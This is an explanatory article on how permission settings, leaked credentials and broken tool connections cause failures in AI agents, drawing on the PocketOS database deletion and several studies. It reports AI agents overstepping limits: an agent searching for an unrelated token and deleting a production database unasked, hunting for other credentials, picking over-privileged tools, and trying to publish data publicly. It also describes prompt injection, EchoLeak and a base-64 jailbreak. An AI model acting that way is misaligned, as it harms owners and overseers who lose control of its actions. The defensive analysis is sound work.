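# Misconfiguration and unsafe tool connections as causes of failure in AI agent systems

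## How an agent is assembled, and what counts as a failure of assembly

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that acts outside the conversation, for example by running a command, changing a database or sending a payment. The model itself only produces text. The software and settings around it, which engineers call the harness, turn that text into action. The harness includes the model's instructions, the tool declarations and the rules on what the model may do without permission.

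People put these parts together, often from components that several companies wrote, and they make mistakes. They may give an agent more access than its task needs, connect it to a tool that later changes, or not decide who should check its work. An assembly failure is one that such a mistake made possible. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), a paper on a scanner for agent code, states that many security failures in practice arise from the software around the model and not from the model alone. This is a premise of the paper, which does not count cases. Such cases are hard to count, partly because assembly mistakes, attacks and model errors often contribute to the same event.

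### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support agent that can read files, query the order database and issue refunds. A customer writes that order 1182 never arrived and asks for a refund.

The harness first builds a prompt, the full text that the model will read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt contains general instructions, a definition of every available tool, a note on permissions (including the folders the agent may write to), a description of the working environment and finally the user's message. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) lists other harness components that can add to the prompt: skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task and may come with scripts; hooks, which run code at fixed points in the agent's work; and definitions of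 subagents, to which the main agent can delegate.

The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a lookup of order 1182. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer. Bolin points out that one user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A single overly broad permission may therefore apply many times before anyone reads a reply.

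The order lookup reaches the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Before MCP, according to *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), developers had to write vendor-specific code for each connection and change it whenever the model or the tool changed. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that runs the agent. It creates clients, which each connect to exactly one server, and the servers provide the tools. A server can run locally or on a remote machine. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a local arrangement in which the host starts the server as a child process on its own computer. Whatever code the server package contains will then run on that computer.

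The client mainly uses two messages. It sends `tools/list` to get each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. It sends `tools/call` with the name of the chosen tool and its arguments, in this case the order number, and the server returns a result or an error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls the tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its context. The same page recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the form of any approval to the application.

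The permission check is therefore a matter for the host and its settings. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a call passes through up to six steps. Anthropic's developer guide gives the order:

1. hooks, which can block the call
2. deny rules
3. ask rules, which refer the call for confirmation
4. the permission mode of the session
5. allow rules
6. a callback, meaning a function in which the developer can program a decision

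Allow rules are applied before the callback, so a safety check placed in the callback does not run on a call that an allow rule has already approved. Written instructions are no substitute for rules. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, Claude Code enforces the rules, and the model does not. An instruction never to refund more than €100 influences what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

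Protection can also cover one component but not another connected to it. Codex runs its own shell tool, which executes typed commands, in a restricted environment called a sandbox. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

Suppose the shop allows order lookups without asking for approval. The orders server logs in to the database with a credential, here a password. The database applies the rights of that account and has no information about the customer's request or the harness's rules. If the account can delete records and the tool accepts any query, the agent can delete records even though its task only involves reading them. MCP partly addresses this by letting a server vary its list of tools according to the caller's authorization, but somebody still has to issue a credential with narrow enough rights.

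The result comes back as text, and the harness adds it to the prompt. The model reads that the order cost €40 and requests a refund of that amount. An ask rule covers refunds, so a member of staff confirms the request. The agent then writes to the customer.

Attackers can also use the returned text to influence the agent. An order record may contain a delivery note that the customer typed. If the note says that support staff must export the customer list, the model will read that sentence alongside its legitimate instructions and may follow it. Placing instructions in text the agent reads is an attack called prompt injection. Tool descriptions can carry such instructions too. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), anyone who can write into a field that the model reads can influence its choices without changing any program code. The model's training affects whether it complies, but the customer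 list can leave the shop only if the agent's tools and permissions allow it.

### The support agent's configuration

The shop could set up this agent with a few lines of configuration. The layout below follows Claude Code, which normally keeps permissions and server declarations in separate files.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(*)", "mcp__orders__query"],
    "ask": ["mcp__refunds__issue_refund"]
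  },
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example-shop/orders-db"],
      "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "blue-kettle-42" }
    },
    "refunds": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example-shop/refunds@2.4.1"],
      "env": { "REFUND_KEY": "${REFUND_KEY}" }
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code lets the agent read files in the working folder by default, so the settings don't need a line to allow it.

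The command `npx` fetches and runs a software package. The refunds entry pins its package to version 2.4.1, but the orders entry names no version, so a later run may fetch different code under the same declaration. This may not happen on every start, because `npx` can reuse a copy already on the machine. Kapner and colleagues add that even when the version is fixed, the package's own dependencies need a lockfile, which records their exact versions.

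Preapproval lets an agent take a class of actions without asking a person each time. `Bash(*)` is a broad preapproval that covers every shell command. Claude Code still doesn't automatically approve certain dangerous deletions, but few other checks remain. A support agent that looks up orders has no obvious need for a shell.

**A secret in plain text.** The file contains the database password itself, whereas the refunds entry refers to a value stored elsewhere. The agent and anyone who can read the file can use the password.

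These settings are worse in combination. The agent can use the shell to read the password from the file, connect directly to the database and bypass any limits the orders tool imposes. The ask rule on refunds has a similar gap, because it covers the refund tool but not a shell command that reaches the payment system another way. Similarly, according to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code can reach files through its built-in file tools or the shell, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

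### Exposure, fault, failure and incident

An exposure is a setting that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever has, so the shop's settings can be exposures even if they have never caused harm. Kapner and colleagues searched public code repositories for such settings, and they state that an exposure is not an exploit. They separate three kinds of evidence: that a declaration exists, that a particular application gives it a certain meaning, and that a real deployment acts on it. A file scan supplies the first and documentation helps with the second, but their study did not measure the third.

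A fault is a defect present in the system, a failure is behaviour that departs from what the system should do, and an incident involves harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI incident is an event that directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

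The unpinned orders package can illustrate all four terms:

- *Exposure without a fault.* The declaration leaves the version open, but the version in use works correctly.
- *Fault without a failure.* The package's maintainers release a version that returns prices in cents instead of euros. The shop's server picks it up overnight, when no customer is asking for a refund.
- *Failure without an incident.* In the morning the agent reads 4,000 as the price of a €40 order and requests a refund of €4,000. The member of staff notices and refuses.
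- *Incident.* A busier colleague approves the next such request, and the shop loses the money.

An event can skip stages. A carefully pinned package may have contained the pricing defect from the start, so the fault would exist without this exposure. A model can also misread a correct price in a harness that has no relevant defect.

### Trigger and condition

In the last step of the refund example, an ordinary request set off the event. Nobody attacked the shop, and the model responded sensibly to the figure it received. It helps to distinguish this trigger from the condition, which is the flaw in the assembly that let the trigger cause harm or made the harm larger. A trigger may be an attack, a model error or an ordinary request, and the same condition can expose the system to more than one of them. For example, the preapproved shell and the readable password would help an attacker who hid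 instructions in a delivery note, and would also let a model that could not find an order connect to the database directly and damage it by mistake.

The framework of Ezell and colleagues is similar to this distinction but not identical. They sort causes into system factors, such as training and the code around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and information in a given deployment; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking an input. Excessive tool access and a malicious web page are both contextual factors. That grouping works for an investigator who wants to list everything that contributed to a failure, but comparing misconfiguration with attacks requires separating conditions, such as excessive access, from triggers, such as a malicious page.

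A workable test is to count a configuration as flawed if another would have prevented or reduced the harm while still allowing the task, given the same model and the same trigger. The alternative must still allow the task because removing every tool would prevent nearly any harm but leave the agent useless. Applying the test takes some judgement, since it depends on what the owner wanted. Kapner and colleagues caution that a broad permission is not necessarily unwanted.

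A failure can involve an attacker, an assembly flaw, both, or neither. Ezell and colleagues describe all of the cases below but do not group them this way.

| | Assembly flaw present | No assembly flaw evident |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker present** | A malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data; its surrounding software did not filter out the instructions or block the disclosure (EchoLeak). | A user encodes a harmful request in base-64, a way of writing data as plain characters, and the model complies with a request it would normally refuse. |
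| **Attacker absent** | An agent with remote command access to a user's computer makes unintended changes that leave the machine unusable. | A coding assistant overlooks an existing part of a program and plans a duplicate. |

Misconfiguration and attack often both contribute to a failure, as in EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found and reported to Microsoft, which fixed it. The method required an email from an attacker and an agent that would read the email, had access to confidential data and could pass that data out. Recording the case only as an attack leaves out how the agent was set up, which is the part that the people who build and run it can change.

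The bottom row also needs careful reading, because a failure without an attacker is not necessarily a misconfiguration. No one attacked the coding assistant, but its error came from how the model handled the task, and better permissions would not have helped it notice the existing code. The damaged computer is less clear-cut. The model made a mistake, and its access allowed the mistake to disable the machine. Someone who had granted that access deliberately, knowing the risk, might dispute that the assembly was flawed.

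For real events, the row is usually easier to establish than the column. Reports tend to mention an attacker if there was one, but choosing between the left and right columns requires the permissions, tool versions and logs. Ezell and colleagues found that public incident databases do not contain activity logs, system details or information about tools. Even for EchoLeak, a well-documented case, they could not fully determine the design and limits of Copilot's surrounding software, because Microsoft has not made them public.

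## Permissions wider than the task

The shop's support agent needs to look up orders and request refunds, but its shell access and the database password it can read let it do much more. Security engineers judge such permissions by the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its current task requires.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which the principle applies to agents: which tools the agent can see, whether it needs a tool at the current step, which arguments it may pass, how much data it gets back, and what authority it can hand to a subagent. The shop's agent needs its orders tool, but if that tool accepts any query, the permitted arguments are too broad. Excess permission like this can go unnoticed because the agent still completes its task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable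 Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) therefore counts an action as an error when it uses more authority than the task reasonably needs, even if the final answer is correct.

### Where the excess comes from

A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs with the developer's rights, so it can open and change any file the developer can. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose extent they could establish, 42% reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. People chose to report these cases, so the 42% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use.

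Access tokens add to the inherited rights. A token is a string that a program sends to a service to prove that it has access, and the token's scope is the set of resources and operations it allows. People often end up using broad tokens for mundane reasons. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a support thread at the cloud hosting company Railway, the user jjao reported that a command failed with a token for one workspace. Someone replied that jjao should use a token for the whole account, and that worked. Unlike a missing right, which causes an error that somebody has to fix, an unused right causes no trouble until something uses it. Unused rights were already common before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions.

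Credentials in files that an agent can read also add to what it can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

Users widen access further when they approve commands in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. An agent meant to work only in a test environment may also be able to change production. If one account owns both environments and the agent holds that account's credential, the service will accept a command against either.

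Agents sometimes use permissions that a task doesn't require. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents several tools that could each complete a task but differed in privilege. Many models chose the more powerful tool, or switched to it after a temporary failure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* puts the rate of such choices above 30% for 6 of 11 agents, over 544 scenarios. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* used simulated tools and tasks for which substitute tools were readily available, so the rate in real deployments could be quite different.

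### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its production database, the live data those firms depended on. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on 25 April, before any recovery, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both had something at stake, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. Both accounts include the same command, but neither includes a log of the agent's session.

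The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of persistent storage, and searched for a token that would let it. According to both accounts, nobody had asked for a deletion. A harness can stop an agent at this point. For example, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews tool calls, aims to block an agent that starts searching for other credentials after a failed login. A rule that sent unfamiliar shell commands to a person for approval could also have stopped the deletion, if the person read the request. Neither account gives Cursor's approval settings on that day.

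The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Keeping the token in a secret store that the agent couldn't read would have prevented this. A sandbox that limited reading to the project folder would have helped only if the file was outside that folder, which is unclear from the accounts. Critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The distinction may matter for blame, but it makes little difference to the system's security, because an agent that can read a credential can use it.

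**The token's rights.** Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. It also allowed production volumes to be deleted, and he says that Railway gave no warning of this when he created it. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account scope, the widest available, though he concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious.

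Railway's documentation supports each of them in part. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for a single environment in a project, which contradicts Crane on resources and environments. None of these types limits a token to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if the domains belonged to production, even a single-environment token would have needed access to production, and the documentation doesn't indicate that Railway would have blocked that token from deleting a volume there. Only a token limited by operation would clearly have prevented the deletion in that case.

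The agent then sent one request containing the instruction `volumeDelete`, and Railway's programming interface (API) carried it out at once. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The request included the token, although a lawyers' commentary on Mondaq calls the command unauthenticated. Authentication, the check on who is calling, worked as designed; the flaw was in authorisation, which determines what the caller may do. A confirmation that the agent could not complete by itself, such as an email to the owner, would have stopped the call. A delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to recover volumes they deleted through its dashboard, but this did not apply to deletions through the API.

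Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so one call removed both. He quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion passed on to the backups and made them look unavailable in the interface, but that Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite. An independent copy that the same token cannot delete protects against this failure. Railway had such copies, but Crane evidently did not know he could count on them.

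The two accounts also differ on how much data survived, mainly because they date from different days. On 25 April Crane wrote that he had restored a three-month-old backup and that all later bookings were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane himself confirmed a recovery on the Sunday, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that he said Railway's chief executive had "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the recent months, which fits Crane's first post but not his later one. The later statements are better evidence of how much was recovered, although the claim that all the data was restored comes from Railway.

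The recovery came too late to help rental firms that Saturday, when they had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### Why an instruction does not enforce a limit

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project configuration. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted rules against guessing and destructive commands, and listed how it had broken them. This reply, which many news reports called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards and in response to a question.

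Written rules of this kind, such as an instruction to the shop's agent never to refund more than €100, influence only what the model attempts. A limit in the interface applies to the call itself. The server checks the token's rights for each request and either runs the operation or returns an error. If the agent has a staging token, its request to delete a production volume fails, whatever reasoning led to it.

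Zhong and colleagues found that the model did not follow instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. In 38, the model ignored the instruction. In 28, the harness had removed the instruction from the prompt when it shortened a long session to save space. Some reports fall into both groups. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it would still not see the ones the harness had removed.

Labels and instructions can still help agents avoid over-privileged tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) compared agents that saw a label with each tool's privilege with agents that saw no label or an irrelevant one. The privilege labels made agents less likely to choose a powerful tool too early, on every model where that happened at a measurable rate. According to the same paper, a plain instruction to follow least privilege helps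 only slightly once failures accumulate. Both measures affect how often an agent oversteps, but they don't limit the damage it can do when it does.

A limit has to be enforced close to the resource it protects, because agents try other routes. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests and watched the agent continue with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. If the database itself had blocked the agent's account, the agent's approach would have mattered much less.

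### What the main controls prevent and cost

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped token | Calls outside the chosen resources or operations | Damage within the scope | Somebody must predict what the task needs, and a scope that is too narrow blocks legitimate work |
| Confirmation | Harmful calls that the reviewer recognises | Calls that the reviewer approves unread, or that the agent can confirm itself | Attention and waiting time; unattended scripts stop |
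| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if somebody notices in time | Leaks, and disruption until the data is back | Extra storage; unwanted data stays longer |
| Separate account for the agent | Use of a person's other rights; contact with production from a test account | Misuse of the account's own rights, or of other credentials the agent can read | More accounts to create, review and close |

After the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours. This delay suits a service with many automated users. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts rely on the API to run authenticated requests without further confirmation, and a mandatory confirmation step would break them. Delayed deletion avoids this problem because the API still responds to scripts as if the volume were deleted immediately.

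A delay helps only if somebody notices the loss before it ends. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% had not noticed at all. A missing production database is easy to notice, but a few missing files in a large project may go unnoticed for more than two days.

Security vendors strongly support giving agents separate accounts. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro for *Nine seconds was all it took* that an agent needs its own account, minimal rights and its own audit trail. Vendors profit from such advice, but the reasoning is sound, because an account with no rights in production cannot delete anything there. This protection depends on the agent not having access to other people's credentials, so a separate account would not have protected PocketOS if the agent could still have read the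 same token.

Tight limits can also lead users to disable them. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked test suites and project builds. The harness then offered to rerun the failed commands outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed some users to switch the sandbox off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring a least-privilege mechanism by its false denials, delays and burden on users, as well as by the attacks it stops.

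#### Do people read approval requests?

Confirmation works only if the person pays attention, and there is good evidence that attention fades. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but most of these prompts concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do not accept everything out of habit.

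In a controlled test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total to only 943.

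Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had no project of their own at risk in the test environment, and a developer guarding a live database might be more careful. Automated review does not fully replace human review. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real actions where an agent had overstepped, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

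The objection is therefore stronger against asking about every action than against asking about a few. A request to delete a production volume should be rare enough to stand out. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and give a stronger warning or ask for extra confirmation when it can't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests a system in which users set reusable rules in plain language for consequences such as spending, sending and deleting, and the system asks them only when the rules require it.

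Some approval requests would mislead even a careful reader. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a command for compiling a program. If the project includes a malicious dependency, the build can read the user's private login key, yet the prompt shows only the familiar command. Experienced users may supervise the agent in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

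### How two acceptable permissions allow a leak

An agent that can both read confidential files and make web requests can leak the files' contents by putting them in a request. Reading a file reveals nothing to outsiders if the contents stay on the machine, and a web request reveals little if the agent has nothing confidential to include.

Suppose the shop lets its agent read the working folder and fetch web pages, both without approval. While looking for the cause of an error, the agent opens the settings file, and the harness adds the contents, including the database password, to the prompt. The model then requests a page on an outside help site and includes the full settings in the web address. The site's operator now has the password. The harness allowed both calls because each complied with its rule. Forbidding uploads would not have prevented the leak, because the data was in the address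 of the page the agent requested.

*SoK*, a survey of trust and authorisation in agents (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), describes a permission policy as a function *P*(*s*, *α*), which takes the current state of the system *s* and a proposed action *α* and returns allow or deny. A rule that always allows web requests ignores *s*. To prevent the leak, the state would have to record that the agent has read something confidential, and the policy would have to refuse outside requests from then on.

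Overly broad permissions can lead to a data leak without an attacker. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode denied the attempt. Prompt injection can also exploit an agent's permissions to read internal files and publish to public sites.

A list of permitted destinations closes many of these routes, but it also blocks research on the open web. It can also be too coarse, because one code-sharing site may host both the company's private projects and public pages. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Zhong and colleagues note that a leaked credential "cannot be unread", so delay, which works well for deletions, does not help after a leak.

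### Settings that do less than their names suggest

An owner may choose a sensible setting and still be wrong about its effect, as happened with Railway's 48-hour recovery window. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer deleted the wrong production volume through the API and asked whether Railway could restore it (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). The thread mentions no agent. An employee answered that the window covered only deletions made in the dashboard and that API deletions were permanent, as the documentation stated. The employee treated this behaviour as normal, but Railway later described the route that the PocketOS agent used as a legacy endpoint.

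In coding agents, a rule on the built-in file tools may similarly fail to cover the shell. Zhong and colleagues found this loophole in 77 of their 290 reports, including cases where an agent could print a forbidden file with the shell command `cat`. Filters that checked a command by its wording were involved in 52 reports, some of them among the same 77. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not block a line of Python that deletes the same file.

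Allow rules can permit more than they appear to. `Bash(python:*)` appears to approve a single program, but Python can start other programs and change files, so Anthropic regards such rules as practically equivalent to approving any command. A sandbox can also be less restrictive than its name suggests. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that Codex and Cursor turn the sandbox on by default but can fall back to running a command outside it if the user agrees.

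A careful reader of the documentation might discover these design limits, but software errors are harder to anticipate. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to keep an agent to read-only work until the user approves a plan. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its constraints, after an agent had deleted files and terminated running processes against explicit instructions. Crane wrote as an aggrieved customer, and his post is a second-hand source for that case.

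The effect of a rule can also depend on the session's mode. Claude Code's auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code execution, such as `Bash(*)`, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. The settings file stays the same throughout, so someone who reads only the file cannot tell whether such a rule is in force.

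## Tool connections that break

An agent with exactly the permissions its task needs can still do harm if its connection to a tool fails. A language model writes text by choosing likely continuations, so its output is usually close to what is needed, but a tool needs input that is exactly right. The shop's order lookup may accept a field called `order_id` but not `order_number`, and the value 1182 but not "#1182".

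*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. One sorts faulty tool calls into seven types, including wrong argument names, wrong argument types and calls to functions that do not exist. Another found that when a request lacks a value the tool requires, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. If a customer writes that a parcel never came but gives no order number, the agent might look up somebody else's order. Much of this evidence comes from older models, and the review reports substantial progress in choosing a single tool correctly. Performance drops when a task needs a series of calls over several turns.

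A tool's results can also go wrong on the way back to the agent. An ordinary program that looks for a missing field in a result often stops with an error. A model receives the result as text and can write a fluent next step even if that text is incomplete or false. This flexibility helps when a format changes harmlessly, but the agent may also keep running when a connection is broken.

### Common ways for a connection to break

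*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults that developers had reported in open-source agent software. Many involved a schema mismatch, in which two components expect different forms of the data they exchange. In the Haystack framework, for example, a function returned nothing where the next component needed a pair of values, and the program crashed. A mismatch can also prevent an agent from finding a tool. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents did not offer its payment dispute tools over MCP, which meant that agents could not call them that way.

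Other connections break because software changes after setup. Shah and colleagues call it dependency drift when changes in outside libraries or runtimes invalidate a program's assumptions about them. The shop's orders package is at risk of this because its version isn't pinned. The interface to the model can also change. After an update to OpenAI's client library, requests from Microsoft's AutoGen framework failed because the library no longer supported a parameter they used.

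Credentials expire, and renewing them can fail. In the Pydantic AI framework, simultaneous requests that used the same login data interfered with each other during a token renewal. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) surveyed practitioners, who rated tool authentication as the MCP fault that takes the most effort to resolve. The agent's response can matter more than the failed login. Arize, a company that sells monitoring for agents, gives the example of an agent that responds to an expired token by asking the user for a password. When the PocketOS agent met an ordinary connection problem, it searched for another token and misused that token's overly broad permission.

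Wrong units, as in the €4,000 refund request, and wrong time zones are harder to detect because the data still has the correct form. Suppose a customer in Paris places an order at 00:30 on 2 May. The orders server returns the time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), as 22:30 on 1 May, but omits the time zone, so the agent uses 1 May as the order date. If the shop accepts claims for 30 days after the order date, the agent will refuse a valid claim on the last day.

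### Errors that never reach the agent

A program swallows an error when it catches it and continues without reporting it. Shah and colleagues found a case in which MindsDB, a data platform, did not report errors from a database deletion, so a user or agent could believe that the deletion had worked. Owotogbe and colleagues list servers that return a success message when the tool has failed. They also describe Basic Memory, a note-keeping server that returned an empty result for certain addresses even though matching notes existed. Such a result looks the same as a correct report that nothing exists. If the shop's server returned an empty list of earlier refunds after a failed query, the agent could refund a customer twice.

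Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested how agents cope with such results. Their software first records a run in which every tool works, then repeats the task with one tool response changed. They tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. Four of the types were failures with a visible sign, such as a timeout, an error message, a refused permission or a changed schema. The agents handled 184 of these 200 runs correctly, and all five passed every scenario with a changed schema. Another four types gave the agents stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without any error message, and here they handled only 95 of 200 runs correctly. (The remaining scenarios tested attacks and false claims.)

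In one scenario, five agents had to report India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. The tool's output included the year, but three of the agents presented the figure as current. The other two reported about 1.43 billion, the figure for 2024.

Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios with faulty data themselves, so they advise treating these results as a hypothesis. Some of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models may do better. But even a stronger model can notice a problem only if the tool's response contains some sign of it. The census response included a year, which was such a sign, but an empty refund list may contain nothing to suggest that the query failed.

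### What developers reported in 40 projects

Shah and colleagues selected 40 popular Python agent projects on GitHub. After several rounds of filtering, they had 13,602 issues (problem reports) and pull requests (proposed code changes). They drew a random sample of 385, in proportion to the types of project, and examined each one by hand. Of the sampled faults, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications.

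The analysis produced 34 fault types in 14 categories, which the researchers grouped into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Faults | Share | Largest category |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | 23% | Interaction with the language model (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 | 18% | Interpretation of inputs (59) |
| Tooling, integration and actuation | 62 | 17% | Use of files, databases and other resources (21) |
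| System infrastructure and reliability | 155 | 42% | Dependencies and environment (72) |

The counts in the table add up to 370, not 385, and the shares are percentages of 370. The study's percentages for root causes are also out of a smaller number, the 361 causes it recorded. Data schema mismatches account for 101 of these (28.0%) and dependency drift for 79 (21.9%). The next most common causes are the complexity of managing the agent's state (14.1%), unstable interfaces to models (11.6%) and failures to pass errors on (8.0%). Missing or incorrect credentials account for only five of the 361.

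About half of the causes are therefore schema mismatches or dependency drift, both of which arise between components that different people may change independently. Their share of the harm may be smaller, because dependency drift often prevents an agent from being installed, which inconveniences the developer but also stops the agent from taking wrong actions such as issuing an incorrect refund. Most of the recorded symptoms were also easy to notice, such as validation errors, interrupted runs and failed builds. Only 24 of the 352 symptoms were anomalies in the agent's behaviour, which often occur without a crash. People can report only the faults they notice, so silent faults are probably more common than the sample suggests.

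The researchers also asked 145 practitioners to rate each fault type's relevance in practice from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 3.97, and 74.9% of ratings were 4 or 5. About 84% of respondents said that the classification broadly matched their experience. Of the four dimensions, tooling had the fewest faults in the sample but the highest mean rating (4.04). The lowest-rated dimension was close behind at 3.93. These ratings support the relevance of the fault types but are weak evidence of how often each occurs. Some respondents pointed out gaps in the classification. One wanted a clearer category for output that has the correct form but is logically wrong, which they said described many of the failures they saw. Others asked for more on coordination between agents and on workflows that wait for a person's approval.

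### Reading an association rule

Shah and colleagues also looked for features that tend to occur together in the same fault. They used an algorithm called Apriori, which finds frequent combinations and expresses them as rules of the form *X* → *Y*. In such a rule, *X* might be a symptom and *Y* a root cause. Three measures help to interpret a rule:

- *Support* is the share of all faults that have both *X* and *Y*.
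- *Confidence* is the share of faults with *X* that also have *Y*.
- *Lift* is the confidence divided by the share of all faults that have *Y*. A lift of 1 means that *Y* is no more common among faults with *X* than among faults in general.

The study's strongest rule from a symptom to a root cause links failed installations of dependencies to dependency drift. There were 28 such failures, and 26 had drift as their root cause. With the 361 recorded root causes as the total, the calculation is:

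- Support = 26 / 361 = 7.2%
- Confidence = 26 / 28 = 92.9%
- Lift = (26 / 28) / (79 / 361) = 4.2

Drift was thus about four times as common among the installation failures as among the faults overall. The study reports the counts and the confidence but not this ratio (the lift), which depends slightly on the total number of faults used. With all 385 faults, it would be 4.5.

A developer whose installation fails has good reason to check the package versions first. But only 26 of the 79 cases of drift (33%) appeared as failed installations, so looking only at failed installations would miss most of the drift.

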